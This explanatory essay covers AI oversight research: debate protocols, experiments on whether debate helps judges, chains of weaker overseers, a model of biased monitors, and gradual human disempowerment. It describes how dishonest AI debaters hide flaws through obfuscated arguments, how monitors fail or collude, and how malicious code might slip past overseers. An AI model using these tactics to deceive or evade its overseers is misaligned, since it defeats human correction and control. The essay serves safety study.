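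Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 170, and Bob asks her to split the total. If she says 95 below 500 and 75 above, Bob points to the upper half, which has only 73. She must then split the 75, and Bob again points to a half with a false count. After about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For numbers up to a trillion, forty rounds would be enough. The judge only has to add small sets of numbers and test whether one number is prime, but she can catch a lie about a total she could never have counted herself.

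Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. When two debaters with opposing answers chose six pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

The debaters in this experiment could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't forge them. Irving and colleagues pointed out that debate depends on this, since two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. Debate therefore gives an overseer a second source of argument, though both sides may still draw on the same evidence. If both debaters rely on a log that a third system falsified, the better debater may win with a false answer.

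### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he always knew which half of the range contained the lie. He could know this because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes what happened when people with ordinary abilities debated physics questions.

Overseers could save a copy of an AI and question it later, which no court can do with a human witness. Barnes and Christiano proposed this for AI debate because dishonest debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. They would save a copy of a debater each time it made a statement and let its opponent question the copy, which wouldn't know how the debate had gone since. A liar would have to settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself.

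They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither knew where. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The other 98% of the time, the argument looks to the judge like one with 1,000 sound steps. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument.

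In a slightly tidied version of Barnes and Christiano's example, two debaters argue about a huge number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater can show quickly that the number isn't prime. The dishonest one claims that it has no prime factor below some value X, and none between X and its square root. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, which may be far too hard. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a good judge. They were more worried about the physics debates, where dishonest arguments were much harder to tell from honest ones.

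This is a serious objection because experts often know things they can't prove to an outsider in a reasonable number of steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could probably verify arguments too large for a person to follow alone, but only if the arguments were still small compared with the computing power used in training. They thought many important decisions rest on arguments that don't meet this condition.

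One later response was to stop splitting arguments into parts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) proved that an honest debater can then win with a moderate amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large program, they would have to document why every piece of the code works.

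### A reply that doesn't require finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the splitting but changed Bob's job. Each round now goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
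4. The debate moves on to that claim, and in the last round a person judges whether it is true.

Bob no longer has to find the mistake. In the example of the huge number, he can give each of Alice's two claims a probability of about one half, while insisting that they can't both be true. Alice then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so her guesses are no better than chance, and on average she gains nothing by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find suitable probabilities with computing power comparable to Alice's.

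An honest Alice can still win if her argument is stable, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. A proof with 100 steps isn't stable, because if each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. An argument that rests on many independent tests, and needs only most of them to be right, can still hold despite a few errors. When an honest argument isn't stable, Bob can defeat it by doubting many steps a little, and the judge then rejects a true answer. That is safer than accepting a false one, but a method that rejects too many true answers won't be much use.

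The main theorem in the first version contained an error in the definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had corrected by July 2026. Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a plainer account of the method. Commenting on it, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She thought it didn't solve the original examples, where the honest arguments were long chains in which errors add up.

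In the same discussion, Irving acknowledged that debate assumes Alice and Bob have roughly the same knowledge, perhaps because they are copies of one model. If Alice is much stronger, she may make arguments that Bob can't defend against. A person can therefore use debate to check a strong system only with the help of an equally strong one, which has to be trained to win.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small language models, versions of Llama with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play this game using questions about long passages. Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou don't regard the result as a refutation of the theory. It shows that models may fail to learn to follow good incentives, but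 it is very weak evidence about larger models.

Even a perfect debate game would solve only part of the problem. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the British government's AI Security Institute listed what else a developer would need, including good human judges and a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviour. The paper's argument also covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous and training can continue while people use the system.

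### Does debate help real judges?

In early experiments, debate helped judges most when they couldn't see the evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debate. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on more kinds of tasks, including mathematics and coding, and found smaller or no gains where judges could already see everything. Much of the early success probably came from debaters quoting useful passages, which helps an overseer who lacks documents more than one who can't understand them.

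*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges that could see the whole problem. A strong model proposed an answer, and a critic (another copy of the same model) could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The paper compared this with "consultancy", in which the strong model defended its answer without a critic. The last column gives the change in the judge's score, which gives equal weight to its accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers.

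| Task | Strong model | Solves alone | Judge | Solves alone | Change due to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | 60.5% | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

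The two small changes could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairs, debate helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. This error matters most in training because it rewards a system for bad work. The gain for the first pair is less certain than it looks, since it fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used simpler instructions.

Debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges treated the critic's opinion as testimony and checked much less of the work themselves once a critic was involved. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. All the tasks also had answers that a program could check.

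They also found that a single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This is convenient because one critique takes few resources. But the theorem's power comes from many rounds, so the experiment provides little evidence about the long debates the theory is meant for.

Other results from 2026 are just as mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% in one comparison but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tried having the two advisers work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger groups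 did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Weak judges may find an agreed account easier to follow, but they are also the least able to notice if the advisers have agreed on something false.

### When the gap in ability grows

Overseers could try to avoid a large gap by working in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well such a chain would work in four games between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. It measured ability with Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 91% of the time.

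| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Expose a false claim to a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden traitor from conversation | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a player from escalating a conflict | 9.4% |

The chances fell further as the strongest system got stronger. Engels and colleagues worked out how many steps would give the best odds in each game. Each added step makes the gaps smaller but is also another place where oversight can fail. If three independent checks each work 80% of the time, all three will work only 51% of the time.

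These figures are too low for anyone to rely on such a chain alone, but they don't measure the chance of controlling a real system. The games have fixed rules, and the overseer can't use the developer's other tools, such as planted questions or detectors. On the other hand, a real system might need to get only one piece of malicious code past its overseers. The differences between the games are probably more informative than the exact numbers. The overseer did best in Debate, which fits the idea that a weak overseer does better when the task makes lies easy to expose.

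### A biased monitor

Each step in such a chain puts one AI system in charge of another. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that these arrangements raise problems economists have long studied, because a supervising model and the models it delegates to have different information and may have different goals. The supervisor may also have goals of its own.

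Bergemann and colleagues studied this with a model of a human, a weak monitor and a strong system. For example, the system might set the dose of a drug. The right dose is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the system learns it. The system may be biased toward a dose that is 0.3 too high. The monitor can see whether the system is biased, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but is itself biased toward doses that are 0.1 too high. The human's loss is the square of the error in the dose, so large errors are much worse than small ones.

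The human first decides how much freedom to give the monitor:

- With approval only, the monitor either lets the system choose any dose or rejects it and imposes a fixed dose of 0.5.
- With limits, the monitor chooses which doses the system may use.
- With rewards, the monitor decides how strongly to reward the system for each dose.

If the system is unbiased, a monitor that can only approve or reject will approve it, and every dose is right. A monitor that can set limits will impose a minimum dose of 0.2, because it wants higher doses than the human does. A monitor that controls the rewards will make every dose exactly 0.1 too high. Extra freedom hurts the human here because the monitor has nothing to correct and uses its freedom to pursue its own preference.

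If the system is biased, the order reverses. The monitor still approves the system instead of using the fixed dose, and every dose is 0.3 too high. Limits help a little, because the monitor imposes a maximum of 0.9, while rewards let it cut the error to 0.1. The best choice depends on how likely the system is to be biased. The figures below are the human's average losses, calculated from Bergemann and colleagues' formulas and multiplied by 1,000.

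| Chance that the system is biased | Approval only | Limits | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 50% | 45 | 33 | 10 |

The monitor's own bias matters just as much. With rewards, the human's loss is the square of that bias. If the bias were only 0.02, the figure in the last column would be 0.4, and giving the monitor full control would be best in all three rows.

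Bergemann and colleagues then found a way to get the right dose every time without knowing the monitor's exact bias. The human prepares a menu of reward schedules, each of which exactly cancels one bias the system might have, and the monitor picks from it. If the true bias is 0.3, the monitor would like to report 0.2, which would leave every dose 0.1 too high. To prevent this, the schedules also reward an absurd dose, such as 1.8, just enough that the system chooses it if the monitor has lied and the right dose is above 0.9. On the same scale as the table, the monitor's average loss would then be about 56 if it lied, compared with 10 if it told the truth, so it tells the truth and the system never gives the absurd dose.

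This ingenious answer to the problem of who oversees the overseer depends on strong assumptions. The monitor must see the system's bias perfectly, the system must respond to rewards exactly as expected, and the human must know roughly how biased the monitor could be. The human must also be willing to let the absurd dose happen, which no sensible hospital would accept. The monitor and the system must also be unable to make side deals, although collusion is the main danger in Tirole's model. The comparison between the three levels of freedom seems more useful in practice. A developer that isn't sure about its monitor should probably let the monitor stop a system before letting it train one.

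AI systems will also help to build the monitors. EleutherAI modelled a future in which AI does a growing share of AI development, and some of this work produces successors that are harder to oversee. Such uncooperative work settles at about 25% of the total in its central estimate, above the 10% it treats as high risk. The share would stay just under 10% if developers accidentally produced uncooperative systems at half the estimated rate, or if finding and fixing them were three to six times as effective as assumed. The 25% is very uncertain because the model treats all misbehaviour as the kind that spreads to later systems, which EleutherAI says isn't true today. One of the model's less certain but more worrying results is that every safe path has an unsafe one that looks almost the same from the outside.

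### When people need AI more than it needs them

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its designers intended. Governments and companies now need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives people influence that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, each company and government has a reason to use it, and their need for people shrinks without anyone deciding that it should.

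In Emerson's terms, people's power over an institution equals its dependence on them. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 5% from AI companies. It could absorb the loss of one AI company far more easily than a general strike. If the shares were reversed, the government could ignore a strike but would have to think hard before it let a regulator shut down an AI system, even though the regulator's legal powers would be the same. People who lived on payments funded by taxes on AI companies might also oppose the shutdown.

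AI systems still depend heavily on people to build the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres, and a company can switch a system off. This dependence gives overseers an advantage that few regulators have over a large industry. But robots and automated factories would reduce the dependence, and switching AI off would do more damage if the economy ran on it.

Countries that live largely on oil are a partial comparison, because their governments don't need much tax from their citizens. Many of them are undemocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so citizens can lose the influence that comes from paying taxes without losing their other influence over the government. Norwegians already had strong courts, parties and a free press when the oil revenue began.

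People could also own shares in the companies that run AI and live on the income without anyone needing their work, as many pensioners do now. This would help a great deal if ownership were widespread. But a pensioner's shares are safe because courts and police, staffed by people, enforce property rights. If AI systems did that work too, people's claim to the income would depend on the systems that produced it.
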